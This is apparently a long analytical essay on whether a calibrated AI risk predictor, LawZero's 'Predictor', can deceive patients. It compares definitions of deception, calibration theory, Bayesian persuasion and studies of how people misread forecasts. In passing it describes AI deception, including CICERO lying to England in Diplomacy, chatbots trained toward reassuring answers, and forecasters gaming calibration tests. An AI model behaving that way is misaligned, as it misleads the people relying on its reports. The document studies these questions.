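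Even so, when an amphibious female signals "beach", the probability that she is amphibious falls from 33% to 30%. She gets 10 instead of the 2 she would have got if the male had known her type, and he gets 8 instead of 10, so she has deceived him on Skyrms's definition. Martínez accepts that misleading someone for gain is an important part of deception, but finds it awkward to accuse her of manipulation when the whole arrangement is as fair as it could be.

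Similarly, if a hospital showed every risk below 3% as "low", it would save staff time, but some patients would end up with less accurate beliefs. Patients might save time too, and might prefer this to a page of figures for every drug. The hospital's gain from a slightly misleading display is therefore only weak evidence that it is exploiting anyone.

### Exploiting the receiver

Birch tries to say what exploitation is without mentioning who gains. On this account, a signal is deceptive if it meets four conditions:

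- **Response:** The signal leads the receiver to do something.
- **Wrong situation:** The receiver does it because it pays off in some other situation, which the signal makes more probable from the receiver's standpoint.
- **Strategy:** The sender gives the signal as part of a repeatable pattern of behaviour that later generations can inherit.
- **Selection:** The pattern has survived at least partly because of what follows when receivers respond in this way.

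The fireflies meet all four. Males fly towards the flash because doing so has led other males to mates, and predators keep flashing because males keep coming.

The receiver can even benefit from being deceived. Adult pied babblers, birds of southern Africa, make a purring call when they bring food, and their young learn to come when they hear it. After an alarm, adults make the same call without food, which draws the young away from the predator. Birch regards this as a kind of white lie. Similarly, a clinic might keep an overly soothing display because calmer patients take the medicine they need.

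The Predictor arguably meets the first three of these conditions but not the fourth. Of every hundred patients who read "2%", two will have the side effect. The answer leads these two to take the drug, because taking it works out well for people who escape the side effect and the answer makes it more probable that they are such people. The Predictor also answers this way consistently, and every copy of the network inherits the pattern. The fourth condition fails because training kept the pattern for its fit to the data, and would have kept it even if every patient had refused the drug.

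### How a signal gets a function

Artiga and Paternotte reach a similar result more directly, using the idea of a function. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Pumping is its function because pumping helped past animals survive and reproduce, which explains why animals have hearts today. The noise didn't help them, so it is a side effect, even though doctors find it useful. A designer's intention can also give something a function. A screwdriver is for turning screws because somebody made it for that purpose, even if nobody ever uses it.

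Under this definition, something is deceptive if it has the function of causing misinformation or stopping someone from learning something, and it does leave someone misinformed. A monkey that mistakes a bush for a leopard and calls out misleads the others, but this is an error and not deception, since alarm calls exist because they were often right. Benefit isn't part of the definition, so it also covers lies that help the hearer or harm the liar.

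Birch objects that this definition is too broad. Suppose an animal has only one call for two dangers. The call leads listeners to consider both more likely, including the one that isn't there, and the call's function is to produce that belief. Birch thinks the animal therefore counts as a deceiver under the definition, although it is doing its best with a limited vocabulary.

The same objection applies to the Predictor, which gives "2%" both to patients who will be harmed and to patients who won't, because the evidence doesn't distinguish them. LawZero presumably wants users to believe the answer, and two in a hundred patients who believe it will expect to be safe and then be harmed. The best reply is that an effect is a signal's function only if it helps explain why the signal exists. Nobody built the Predictor to give those two patients a false expectation, and it would be a better product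 if it didn't.

Krstić applies the functional account to people who don't realise that they are misleading anyone. Women in Renaissance Venice used drops of belladonna to enlarge their pupils. Krstić interprets later research as showing that large pupils attract men because they suggest sexual arousal. The women knew that the drops made them attractive, but not that the drops worked by creating a false impression. Krstić says they were deceptive without intending to mislead, much like a *Photuris* female that flashes because food then arrives. Mele's remark about the keys is different because the function of a sincere report is to pass on what the speaker believes.

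This approach also covers deception without any signal, such as camouflage. In *We Should Move on from Signalling-Based Analyses of Biological Deception* (2025), Krstić argues that signalling-based accounts can't explain such cases. The difference could matter for a medical website that hid a safer drug at the bottom of a long page. The site would send no false signal about the drug, but its layout might still have the function of keeping patients from finding it.

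### What training selects for

The function of the Predictor's answers depends on which of their effects explain why the network gives them. In LawZero's design, Bengio and colleagues require a training objective with a single best solution, the exact posterior. They choose this target because it has no separate policy about what to report and no further objective for the report to serve. Consequence-invariant training then keeps the effects of released answers from influencing how the network is trained.

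Training changes a network many times and keeps the changes that bring its answers closer to the target. This is a kind of selection, and it favours accuracy relative to the data and the prior. The patient's misreading plays no part in it. If every patient understood percentages perfectly, the same training run would produce the same network, and it would still answer "2%". The misreading is a side effect of the answer, just as the heart's thump is a side effect of pumping blood.

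Errors in the target don't change this. A Predictor that understates a risk because of poor trial data is in Mele's position, since passing on mistakes isn't the function of its answers.

A chatbot could give the same answer, but with a different function. LawZero argues that training an assistant to please people makes it, in effect, care about the consequences of its outputs. Suppose human raters preferred answers that made them feel safe, so training strengthened the chatbot's habit of giving a small risk without explaining it. If raters liked those answers because they misread them, the misreading would help explain the habit, and the chatbot's "2%" would have the function of misleading. Telling the two systems apart would require knowing how each was trained, since that one answer would be the same.

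The Predictor could acquire such a function from outside in one way. LawZero's rule covers its own choice among saved versions of a network, but not a pharmacy that tries predictors from several companies and keeps whichever one leads to the most drug sales. If all the predictors matched the same posterior exactly, they would give the same numbers, and the pharmacy would have no reason to prefer one. Real predictors would have different priors and errors, so the pharmacy might settle on one that understated risks. The website would then show that predictor's low numbers because of their effect on patients, even though nothing in the predictor's training rewarded that effect.

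### How a display acquires the function of misleading

A company can also introduce this kind of selection without changing the Predictor. Suppose an online pharmacy tests two ways of showing the same 2% chance of a side effect. The first adds that about two in every hundred patients like this one will have the side effect. The second adds only a green tick. One in ten people who see the first display conclude that the side effect can't happen to them, compared with four in ten who see the second. With either display, 80% of the people who draw that conclusion buy the drug, compared with 50% of those who don't.

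The first display therefore sells to 53% of readers (0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 50%) and the second to 62% (0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 50%), so the pharmacy keeps the second, the green tick. The whole nine-point lead comes from the extra misreading, so the misreading explains why the pharmacy chose this display. On the functional account, the display now has the function of misleading, and it deceives the patients who misread it.

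The pharmacy's staff may not know this has happened. If they looked only at sales, they knew the result but not how the display produced it, like the Venetian women who used belladonna. If they later discovered the cause and kept the green tick anyway, it would be much harder to deny that they intended to mislead. A designer who chose the tick to mislead would have given the display that function before any test.

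Whether the green tick deceives depends less on how many people it misled than on why it sold better. Suppose instead that it sold better only because the page loaded faster on phones. It might mislead just as many patients, but the misreading would be a by-product, which Birch's fourth condition excludes. The pharmacy could test whether the misreading caused the lead in sales by correcting it for some customers, perhaps with one extra sentence, and seeing whether the lead disappeared.

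Functions can also change. Artiga and Paternotte favour a theory on which a trait's function depends on what has kept it in use recently. Feathers, for example, may first have kept animals warm and later helped them fly. Similarly, a hospital might choose a short display because it is easy to read, then keep it for years because patients who misread it ask fewer questions. The display would then have become deceptive, even though its design had stayed the same. Whether anyone is to blame is a separate matter, which depends on what the hospital knew and what it owed its patients.

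### Definitions from AI research

Two surveys of deception in AI use definitions like these. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) defines deception as systematically causing false beliefs in order to achieve some outcome other than the truth, and doesn't require an AI system to literally have beliefs or goals. Its best-known example is CICERO, which Meta built to play the strategy game *Diplomacy*. Playing as France, CICERO agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea and then promised England that it would defend England there. The lie helped it win, which is an outcome other than the truth.

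This definition excludes the Predictor almost by design, because the Predictor is trained only for accuracy. Even if it misled every patient in the same way, its predictions would still be aimed at the right answer. The pharmacy's green tick does meet the definition, because it systematically causes false beliefs and the pharmacy keeps it to help sales.

*AI Deception* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, November 2025), a survey with the same main title, gives a more formal definition. A signal is deceptive if the receiver's action brings the signaller an actual or potential gain, if the action is rational given what the receiver believes, and if that belief differs from the signaller's own. The Predictor plausibly meets the second and third conditions, because buying the drug is rational for a patient who believes the risk is zero, while the Predictor's estimate is 2%.

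The first condition is less clear than it looks, because "potential gain" could cover many things. Chen and colleagues count continued use and good evaluations as benefits to a system, and a Predictor that patients find reassuring may well get more use. But to distinguish deception from error, they check whether a signal becomes more likely as it becomes more useful to the signaller. The Predictor's 2% wouldn't change if reassuring patients became twice as valuable. They also discuss a model that produces engaging answers without regard to whether they are true. Those answers raise usage, which affects how the company deploys the model. They think this can look like deception, and the pharmacy's product has the same structure, with sales in place of usage.

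### The definitions compared

The table covers the case where the Predictor meets LawZero's training requirements and the pharmacy has kept the green tick because the resulting misreading increases sales.

| Definition | Does the Predictor alone deceive? | Does the pharmacy's product deceive? |
|---|---|---|
| Chisholm and Feehan (broadest) | Yes. Its answer helps to cause a false belief. | Yes. The green tick causes more false beliefs. |
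| Skyrms | No. It gains nothing from being misread. | Yes, if the probabilities are the patients' own. The pharmacy gains sales, and patients miss a safer drug. |
| Fallis and Lewis | No. Nothing reinforces the misreading. | Sometimes. The pharmacy gains, but measures of accuracy can disagree about whether a patient's beliefs got worse. |
| Birch | No. Patients' responses didn't help to preserve its way of answering. | Yes. Patients buy as if there were no risk, and the display survives because they do. |
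| Artiga and Paternotte | No. The function of its answers is to match the posterior. | Yes. The misreading explains why the pharmacy kept this display. |
| Krstić | No. Its answer is like a sincere report, even when it is wrong. | Yes, even if the staff looked only at sales. |
| Park and colleagues | No. Its training pursues only accuracy. | Yes. It systematically causes false beliefs, and the outcome it promotes is sales. |
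| Chen and colleagues | No. The patient's belief differs from its estimate, but its answers don't depend on any gain. | Yes, if the product as a whole is the signaller. Patients act on the false belief, and the pharmacy profits. |

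## What can a calibrated probability leave out?

A calibrated 2% can misinform the patient even when the company displays it fairly and the patient reads it correctly. We have so far treated the 2% as the right answer, but calibration describes a long series of forecasts and guarantees little about any one of them.

Suppose one patient in five carries a gene that raises the yearly risk of the side effect to 8%, while everyone else's risk is 0.5%. The average risk is 0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 8% = 2%. A predictor that gives "2%" for every patient is perfectly calibrated.

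| Patients | Number | Actual risk | Expected cases in a year | Risk reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-carriers | 800 | 0.5% | 4 | 2% |
| Carriers | 200 | 8% | 16 | 2% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 2% | 20 | 2% |

Carriers face four times the reported risk and non-carriers a quarter of it, which matters for the choice between the two drugs. The alternative carries a 0.5% risk. If the gene doesn't affect that risk, non-carriers would gain nothing by switching, but switching all 200 carriers would reduce the expected number of cases from 20 to 5.

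Dawid (2014) gives a more extreme example in *On Individual Risk*. In a place where it rains every other day, one forecaster announces a 50% chance of rain every day. Another has a crystal ball and announces 100% or 0%, always correctly. Both are calibrated overall, and Dawid treats this kind of calibration as only a "sanity check".

A calibrated probability is still worth having. The lecture notes *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) include a result that, roughly, someone who has only a calibrated predictor's numbers to go on does best by treating them as the true probabilities. If patients accept any risk below 3%, taking the drug is the right choice for someone who knows only the 2% figure, but the wrong choice for a carrier who knows about the gene.

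In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart recommend judging forecasters by the Brier score, the average squared error, because it reflects both calibration and how well a forecaster sorts cases into groups with different risks. In the drug example, predicting "2%" for everyone scores 0.0196, and giving each group its own risk scores 0.0187 (lower is better). The score improves by less than 5%, although the carriers' predicted risk quadruples. Most of the score comes from chance that neither predictor can remove, so a company that looked only at average scores might see little reason to collect the gene.

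### The posterior averages over missing facts

LawZero is aiming for an exact posterior, which takes more than calibration. An exact posterior uses everything in the question's context, so if the context includes a positive gene test, and the data show how the gene affects risk, the answer should be 8%. A predictor that ignored the test and answered "2%" for everyone would be calibrated, but it wouldn't match the posterior.

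If the context leaves out the gene, however, the posterior is an average over both possibilities:

P(harm | x) = P(carrier | x) × P(harm | carrier, x) + P(non-carrier | x) × P(harm | non-carrier, x)

Without the test result, the risk averages out to 0.2 × 8% + 0.8 × 0.5%, or 2% again. A crude predictor that ignores gene tests and a perfect one that never received the result would therefore give the same answer. More computing power would bring the Predictor closer to this 2%, not to the carrier's 8%.

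Bengio and colleagues accept that average calibration isn't enough and are especially concerned about confident falsehoods. They argue that with enough computation, the Predictor will almost never be highly confident where the posterior is not. This guards against a network that approximates the posterior badly, but it doesn't help the carriers, because here the posterior itself is 2%.

The system may still have found that the gene matters, if the Explainer, which suggests relevant statements, proposed "this patient carries the gene". A deployer who then releases only "2%" leaves out the most useful part of the calculation. A patient who read "about 2% overall, but 8% if you carry a gene that one person in five has" could ask for a test. The system can find the gene's effect only if the training data contain some evidence of it.

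### Calibrated by its own lights

A forecaster's probabilities can imply that the forecaster will be well calibrated even when this is false. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, proved that a coherent Bayesian, someone whose probabilities are consistent and who updates them by Bayes' rule, is certain under their own prior that they will be well calibrated. This holds even if the prior is foolish.

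Dawid thought this had "destructive implications for the theory of coherence", since real forecasters are often badly calibrated and a coherent one can't allow for that possibility. *Failure of Calibration is Typical* (2013) strengthens the point by showing that every Bayesian forecaster fails to be calibrated on "typical" sequences of data, though it grants that a practical statistician has no special reason to worry. "Typical" is a topological term here and doesn't mean "probable". The result is still a good reason not to take a forecaster's confidence in its own calibration as evidence that it is calibrated.

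Dawid's forecaster also learns each outcome before making the next forecast, whereas LawZero's Predictor normally wouldn't, because its dataset is fixed. In the earlier example, where a drug harmed either 1% or 5% of patients, the Predictor answered 2%, which won't match the frequency among that drug's patients whichever rate is correct. The errors can cancel out over many similar drugs if the prior is good, but 2% still understates the risk for people taking a drug that harms 5% of patients.

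### Passing the test without knowing anything

The obvious remedy is to check the forecasts against what happened. A standard calibration score does this by grouping the days on which a forecaster gave the same probability p:

C = Σₚ (share of those days with rain − p)² × (share of all days with forecast p)

A perfectly calibrated forecaster scores zero. Unfortunately, a forecaster can get arbitrarily close to zero without knowing anything about the weather.

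A forecaster who follows a fixed rule can't stay calibrated against every possible sequence. An adversary who knows the rule and controls the weather can make it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keep it dry otherwise, so that every forecast looks bad. Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster who is allowed to randomise can stay calibrated, because the adversary then can't know the next forecast in advance.

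Their later survey, *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011), gives a short proof that treats forecasting as a game in which Nature's gain is the forecaster's loss. The forecaster may announce only 0, 1/k, 2/k and so on up to 1. If Nature had to reveal its strategy first, including any probabilities it uses, the forecaster could work out the chance of rain each day and round it to the nearest permitted number. Over a long enough series, this would keep the expected score to about 1/k or less. By the minimax theorem, a basic result about such games, the forecaster has a randomised strategy that does equally well even if Nature reveals nothing.

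A forecaster can use a simpler trick to improve its calibration record, which is to announce probabilities it knows are wrong. Suppose it has announced 40% for 100 events and only 30 of them happened. It then announces a 40% chance of heads for each of 100 tosses of a fair coin. About 50 come up heads, so about 80 of the 200 events it gave 40% have happened, and its record looks well calibrated.

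Honest forecasters can score worse on calibration than strategic ones. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (2024) discusses a case where chance alone makes an honest forecaster's distance from calibration grow at least as fast as the square root of the number of forecasts. A strategic forecaster can keep that distance to a power of the logarithm of the number of forecasts, which grows far more slowly. LawZero's training objective measures distance from the posterior, not calibration, so it wouldn't reward this strategy. A hospital that chose among predictors by calibration score alone might reward it.

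Harder tests catch some ignorant forecasters, but not all. Suppose the weather alternates between two dry days and two wet ones. A constant 50% forecast passes a test on all days, odd days or even days, but fails a test on only the days that follow two dry ones. Yet Foster and Vohra report that a forecaster who doesn't know the process can pass every check of this kind that a computer could run. Alvaro Sandroni proved a more general result. If a test ends after a fixed number of forecasts, and a forecaster who knows the true probabilities almost always passes it, an ignorant forecaster can pass it too.

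There are ways to avoid Sandroni's result. Lance Fortnow and Vohra designed a quick test that an ignorant forecaster could pass only by factoring large numbers, which has no known efficient method on ordinary computers. It is more practical to compare forecasters. If one of two forecasters knows the true probabilities, a test can identify which one, and the Brier score is a good basis for the comparison. A calibrated record might show only that the Predictor has the average rate right for a drug, so a hospital that wants to know whether its forecasts capture more than that should compare them with a rival's on the same patients.

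### Calibration within subgroups

The natural reply to the gene example is to require calibration among carriers and non-carriers separately. In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) generalise this as "multicalibration". They choose a large family of groups, which may overlap, and a tolerance α. Within each group, the people who receive a given prediction must have an average risk within α of that prediction, though the formal definition exempts a small fraction of the group.

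Their algorithm finds a group where the predictions are off, corrects them, and repeats. In the drug example, it could start with 2% for everyone, find that carriers have the side effect 8% of the time, and raise their prediction to 8%. It would then lower the non-carriers' prediction to 0.5%. These corrections reduce the average squared error by 0.00072 and 0.00018, which add up to the difference between the two Brier scores above. Every correction of a real error reduces the squared error, which can't fall below zero, so the process has to stop. Multicalibration therefore loses almost no accuracy.

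Hébert-Johnson and colleagues discuss a similar genetic case. Tay-Sachs disease is much more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population. A company that predicts genetic risks shouldn't hide this difference or rely on ancestry alone. Aiming for multicalibration would lead it to look for further differences in risk within both populations.

The method has several limits:

- **Missing data:** The algorithm can't check carriers as a group if nobody recorded who they are. The 20 patients who will have the side effect are also a group, and all of them read "2%", but only hindsight can identify them.
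- **Small groups:** One patient in five is plenty. A mutation that affects one person in 100,000 may leave too few cases to measure.
- **Computing time:** Thirty yes-or-no facts about each patient already define about 440,000 groups based on four facts at a time. The amount of data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but the basic algorithm's running time grows in proportion to it. Some families of groups have a structure that allows a shortcut, but Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that none exists in general, under standard cryptographic assumptions.
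- **Tolerance:** With α set at ten percentage points, "2%" for everyone would pass, since 8% and 0.5% are both within ten points of 2%. A rare but serious side effect needs a much stricter standard, and so more data.

If the Predictor matched the true probabilities given each patient's context, it would be multicalibrated for every group that the context identifies. Multicalibration is therefore a useful check on how close a trained network is to those probabilities, but it can't recover a fact missing from both the context and the records.

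### No group is obviously the right one

Even the carrier's 8% is an average, because carriers also differ in age, dose and other genes. Suppose a patient is over 70 and has weak kidneys. The side effect occurs in 3% of patients over 70 and 6% of those with weak kidneys, and hardly anyone in the data belongs to both groups. Deciding which number applies to this patient is an example of the reference class problem, which the philosopher Hans Reichenbach described in 1949. Narrowing the group to people exactly like the patient doesn't help, because it would contain nobody else.

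A Bayesian predictor does give one answer, since its prior includes assumptions about how age and kidney disease combine. A different reasonable prior could give another answer, and the data may not support one over the other. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the difficulty affects all the main interpretations of probability, including those that treat it as a degree of belief. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) makes a similar point about medicine. Calling a patient's risk a degree of belief doesn't settle which facts should determine it.

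*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) denies that this is a problem. It argues that models construct probabilities, so the patient never had one true probability that a choice of group could get wrong. This may be right about what probabilities are, but in practice somebody still has to choose the model and the context, and that choice may change which drug the patient takes.

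*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) shows that the problem shrinks when a model makes predictions about many people. Suppose one model gives every patient a 2% chance of a side effect, while another gives carriers of a gene 8% and non-carriers 0.5%. Nobody can measure an individual's probability, but a hospital can take the patients to whom the second model gives the higher probability, here the carriers, and count how many have the side effect. The models' predictions for this group differ by six percentage points, so at least one must be wrong, and the hospital can use the count to correct it. Repeating the procedure leaves two models that agree about almost everyone.

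Roth and Tolbert estimate that it takes roughly 34,000 data points to make two reasonably good models agree to within five percentage points on 95% of people. That is manageable for a hospital system, but five points is a wide margin here, since predictions of 0.5% and 2% would count as agreement. And two models that both lacked data on the gene would both predict 2%, so there would be no disagreement to investigate.

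### How accurate reports can steer a judge

In the examples so far, the gene was missing by accident. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows what someone can achieve by deliberately choosing what another person will learn. In one of its examples, a prosecutor wants convictions, while the judge wants correct verdicts and convicts whenever the probability of guilt is at least 50%. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, the judge knows exactly how the investigation works, and the law requires the prosecutor to report the result truthfully.

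With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone. A perfect investigation would convict the guilty 30%. The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that returns "g" for every guilty defendant and for three-sevenths of the innocent ones, and "i" for the rest. Out of 100 defendants:

| Result | Guilty | Innocent | Probability of guilt | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "g" | 30 | 30 | 50% | Convict |
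| "i" | 0 | 40 | 0% | Acquit |

The judge convicts 60 defendants, knowing that only 30 of them are guilty. If the prosecutor reported the results as probabilities, those probabilities would be perfectly calibrated, since half of the "50%" defendants are guilty and none of the "0%" defendants are. The prosecutor's only constraint is that the judge's probabilities must average to the starting 30%, and they do: 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0% = 30%.

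It's hard to call this deception. The judge holds no false belief about the investigation, and the judge's probabilities become more accurate on average (the Brier score falls from 0.21 to 0.15). But the reports don't help the judge reach more correct verdicts. Acquitting everyone would be right in 70 cases out of 100, and following the reports is also right in 70, with 30 correct convictions and 40 correct acquittals. Only the prosecutor benefits, and 30 innocent people are convicted.

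### Experts who must pass a calibration test

The prosecutor's method depends on having to choose an investigation in advance and report its result honestly. Most experts face no such requirement, but Jain and Perchet (2026) prove in *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* that an expert who must pass a regular calibration test has exactly as much power as the prosecutor had.

In Jain and Perchet's model, an expert who knows the true probabilities makes a forecast in each period. The decision-maker knows neither the process that generates outcomes nor the expert's strategy, and checks only whether past forecasts match the observed frequencies. If they do, the decision-maker trusts the next forecast; otherwise, the expert incurs a penalty. Jain and Perchet prove that when the penalty is large enough and the process has stable long-run statistics, the expert's best average payoff equals the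 payoff from Bayesian persuasion.

The proof depends on working out which forecasts can pass the calibration test. An expert can pass by mixing cases with different probabilities and announcing their average, but not by announcing more certainty than the evidence supports. Jain and Perchet illustrate this with ten days of weather, where each day has an 80% chance of being like the day before.

| Forecaster | Higher forecast | Lower forecast | Passes? |
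|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 80% (rain on 4 of 5 days) | 20% (rain on 1 of 5) | Yes |
| Coarse | 60% (rain on 3 of 5 days) | 40% (rain on 2 of 5) | Yes |
| Extreme | 100% (rain on 4 of 5 days) | 0% (rain on 1 of 5) | No |

Their main application is a financial platform that earns a reputation from precise forecasts but gets more attention from vague ones, because users stay to look for more information. The true probability that the market will be in a good state is always either 5% or 95%. With suitable weights on reputation and attention, the platform does best by announcing 15% or 85%. When it knows the probability is 5%, it announces 85% one time in nine. This is a lie on the traditional definition if the platform wants users to believe that number. The forecasts are still calibrated, because (8/9) × 95% + (1/9) × 5% = 85%.

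Calibration does give the decision-maker some protection. Jain and Perchet show that someone who acts on calibrated forecasts will do at least as well in the long run as someone who always takes the same action. But this protection can be small. The judge reaches 70 correct verdicts, and would reach just as many by always acquitting.

A more suspicious decision-maker could use the subgroup checks described above. Anyone who sorted the coarse weather forecasts by the previous day's weather would eventually notice that it rains on 80% of days after rain, whether the forecast was 60% or 40%. But this works only if the decision-maker can see the relevant fact, and patients who don't know whether they carry the gene can't sort themselves by it.

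Jain and Perchet also consider an expert who knows nothing about the process. This expert can pass the test too, as Foster and Vohra's theorem implies, but can't guarantee as high a payoff. So an expert with something to gain can steer people more effectively if they know the true probabilities.

### Who chooses what goes into the question?

The prosecutor and the platform both choose their reports for their effect on readers. Consequence-invariant training is meant to prevent this, so it gives the Predictor no incentive to mix carriers with non-carriers or to report 85% when its estimate is 5%.

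The people who use the Predictor may have such reasons. Suppose an online pharmacy's patients refuse any drug with more than a 3% risk of a particular side effect. If the pharmacy includes gene tests in the context, the 800 non-carriers in every 1,000 patients buy the drug and the 200 carriers refuse it. If the pharmacy leaves the tests out, everyone reads "2%" and buys the drug. Leaving them out raises sales by a quarter and the expected number of people with the side effect from 4 to 20. The pharmacy hasn't changed the Predictor or its answer, and the Predictor's record would pass a calibration test.

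Making the output less detailed has the same effect. The pharmacy could include the gene tests, receive answers of 0.5% and 8%, and show every patient the average. Someone could also interfere earlier, by selecting the training data. Bengio and colleagues require that nobody curate the data adversarially. They think it would be difficult to do this successfully, but their analysis doesn't cover how to prevent it. They also mention that someone might engineer the prior so that even an exact posterior would steer users towards harm.

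A clinic might leave out the gene for innocent reasons, such as the cost of the test or the patient's privacy, and 2% would then be the best number available. Ward and colleagues' test for intention could separate the two cases by checking whether the pharmacy would still leave out the gene if patients were certain to buy the drug anyway. To tell the cases apart, patients would need to know not only the number but also which facts went into the question, which relevant ones the deployer left out, and whether anyone averaged the answers afterwards.

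## How do people misread accurate probabilities?

Even if the clinic includes the gene test and shows the patient exactly what the Predictor returned, the patient may still believe a different number. Most of the evidence on how this happens comes from weather and election forecasts, because the public has been reading probabilities in them for decades. A smaller, newer set of experiments tests how people read the outputs of AI systems.

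### Measuring the belief gap

The belief gap is the difference between the probability a system reports and the probability the user holds after reading it. If a patient reads "2%" and now thinks the risk is 10%, the gap is eight percentage points. When the reported probability p is correct and the user believes q, the expected squared error of the user's belief is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

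The first term on the right is the error due to chance, which is still 0.0196 for a 2% risk. The second is the square of the belief gap. If a user believes the risk is 10%, the expected error therefore rises by about a third, to 0.0260, even though the reported probability was exactly right.

The basic way to measure the gap between a reported probability and what people believe is to show them the report and then ask how likely the event is. Averaging their answers can hide errors. If the report gives a risk of 2%, and 80 patients in 100 conclude that the risk is zero while the other 20 conclude that it is 10%, the average belief is exactly 2% even though nobody believes 2%. The average squared gap shows the errors because it is zero only when everyone believes the reported figure, and here it is 0.0016.

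It also helps to get estimates from a second group who never saw the report. If they guess 10% and the people who read "2%" say 5%, the report left its readers three points off but still brought their estimates five points closer to the truth. Readers can also be right to believe a different number from the one reported. A patient who knows they carry the risky gene should believe 8%, even if the clinic calculated 2% without the gene test.

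### What the percentage refers to

A patient can also repeat the number correctly but misunderstand it. In *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* (2005), Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues asked 750 people in New York, Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens what a "30% chance of rain tomorrow" means. The choices were that it will rain on 30% of days like tomorrow, for 30% of the time, or in 30% of the region. Meteorologists mean the first. About two thirds of the New Yorkers chose it, but only a fifth to a third of people in the European cities did. The most common answer there was "30% of the time". Some people gave other explanations in their own words, such as that three in ten meteorologists expect rain.

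People who choose "time" or "region" think that a 30% chance of rain means it will rain for 30% of the time or in 30% of the region, so they think that it will definitely rain. They would answer "30%" if asked for the forecast, but their own probability of rain is 100%, so their belief gap is 70 points.

These misreadings made little difference to whether people would carry an umbrella on an hour's errand. On average, people who understood the forecast would take one at a 56% chance of rain, compared with 54% for the "time" group and 51% for the "region" group. That makes sense, because if it rains for 30% of the day, the chance that any given moment is wet is about 30%. The misreadings matter more when a decision depends on whether it rains at all. *Not as gloomy as we thought* (2018) gives the example of a farmer who takes a 20% chance of rain to mean certain rain, puts off the harvest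 and loses part of the crop.

People can misread drug risks in the same way. Gigerenzer and colleagues describe a psychiatrist who told patients that Prozac, an antidepressant, carried a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem. Many thought they would have problems in 30–50% of their sexual encounters. When the psychiatrist instead said that three to five of every ten patients have such problems, patients seemed less anxious. Similarly, a patient could take a "2%" risk from a daily pill to mean problems on about seven days a year.

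To prevent this misreading, Gigerenzer and colleagues propose saying what the percentage refers to. They suggest explaining in forecasts that at least a trace of rain falls the next day on three out of ten occasions when meteorologists make this prediction. This is almost the definition of calibration, so the deployer of a calibrated predictor could truthfully say something similar: "Of every 100 patients who get this answer, about two have a serious side effect within a year."

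They didn't test this remedy, and *Not as gloomy as we thought* finds that earlier attempts to clarify rain forecasts had helped only slightly, if at all. It argues that the surveys exaggerated the problem, because "30% of the days like tomorrow" is an awkward phrase and people avoid answers that are hard to picture. In one earlier survey with two differently worded questions, 29% of people got the first right and 19% the second, but only 7% got both. When the researchers offered a less awkward correct answer, about the share of computer simulations that show rain, more people chose it. But 29% of the people in a pilot study thought this answer referred to a number of forecasters, so some who chose it may have misunderstood the forecast in a different way.

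Practice doesn't seem to solve the problem either. Gigerenzer and colleagues found that people who had lived with probabilistic forecasts for a larger share of their lives were only slightly more likely to choose the right meaning (a correlation of 0.2). Americans have had such forecasts since 1965, but the psychologist Susan Joslyn, who studied 450 American college students, estimates that only about half of people know what a chance of rain means (Begley, *20% chance of rain, 100% chance of innumeracy*).

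### A chance mistaken for an amount

People can also confuse a candidate's chance of winning an election with their share of the vote, because forecasts give both as percentages. In *Projecting Confidence* (2020), Westwood, Messing and Lelkes showed 4,151 Americans a forecast for an imaginary Senate race. Some read the candidate's expected share of the vote, some the chance of winning, and some both. Under the experiment's polling assumptions, an expected 55% of the vote corresponds to an 87% chance of winning, so readers of either number had much the same evidence.

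| Forecast shown | Average belief about the chance of winning | Average belief about the vote share |
|---|---|---|
| 87% chance of winning | 69.9% | 64.6% |
| 55% of the vote | 59.6% | 56.5% |

People who read "87%" believed, on average, that the probability was 69.9%, about 17 points lower. If 87% was the right probability, someone who believed 69.9% would have an expected squared error of 0.142, compared with 0.113 for someone who believed 87%. The readers also expected a landslide, guessing on average a vote share almost ten points too high.

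Some people mistook a candidate's chance of winning for the candidate's vote share. Among those who saw only the chance of winning, 8.6% estimated a vote share within one percentage point of that number. Showing people both numbers cut this to 2.1%, but it also made them less accurate about the chance of winning than those who saw it alone.

Reasonable doubt may explain part of the 17-point gap. Many forecasters had given Hillary Clinton more than a 90% chance in 2016, so a reader who remembered this had reason to discount a forecast of 87%. Also, 17% of participants answered 50% to both questions, and they may have meant "I don't know".

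In a second experiment, Westwood and colleagues paid 1,171 people to play a voting game in which voting cost $1 and each player gained $2 if their team won or lost $2 if it lost. Most players could recall the probability they had seen. When that probability was 20 percentage points from 50%, voting fell by 3.4%, but the forecast vote share had no detectable effect. Scores on a test of skill with probabilities didn't predict who would respond this way, so a deployer can't assume the effect is limited to people who are bad at maths.

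A patient could make the first mistake by reading that a treatment has a "90% chance of working" and expecting 90% of their pain to go away. A clinic could give the size of the benefit as well as its probability, but the election result is a reason to test first whether patients understand the two numbers together.

### A probability taken as a definite answer

People sometimes don't notice that a forecast is uncertain. *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users* (2021), a review from Joslyn's laboratory, calls this the "deterministic construal error". Savelli and Joslyn discovered it by accident when they showed people a temperature forecast with a bracket marking the range in which the temperature would fall with 80% probability. Although a prominent key explained the bracket, 36% of people took the top for the daytime high and the bottom for the night-time low.

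The researchers tried dashed lines, blurred ends, a key inside the graphic and a plain "plus or minus" figure, but people made the error about as often each time. When the researchers removed the graphic and wrote the forecast in words and numbers, 94% of people read it correctly.

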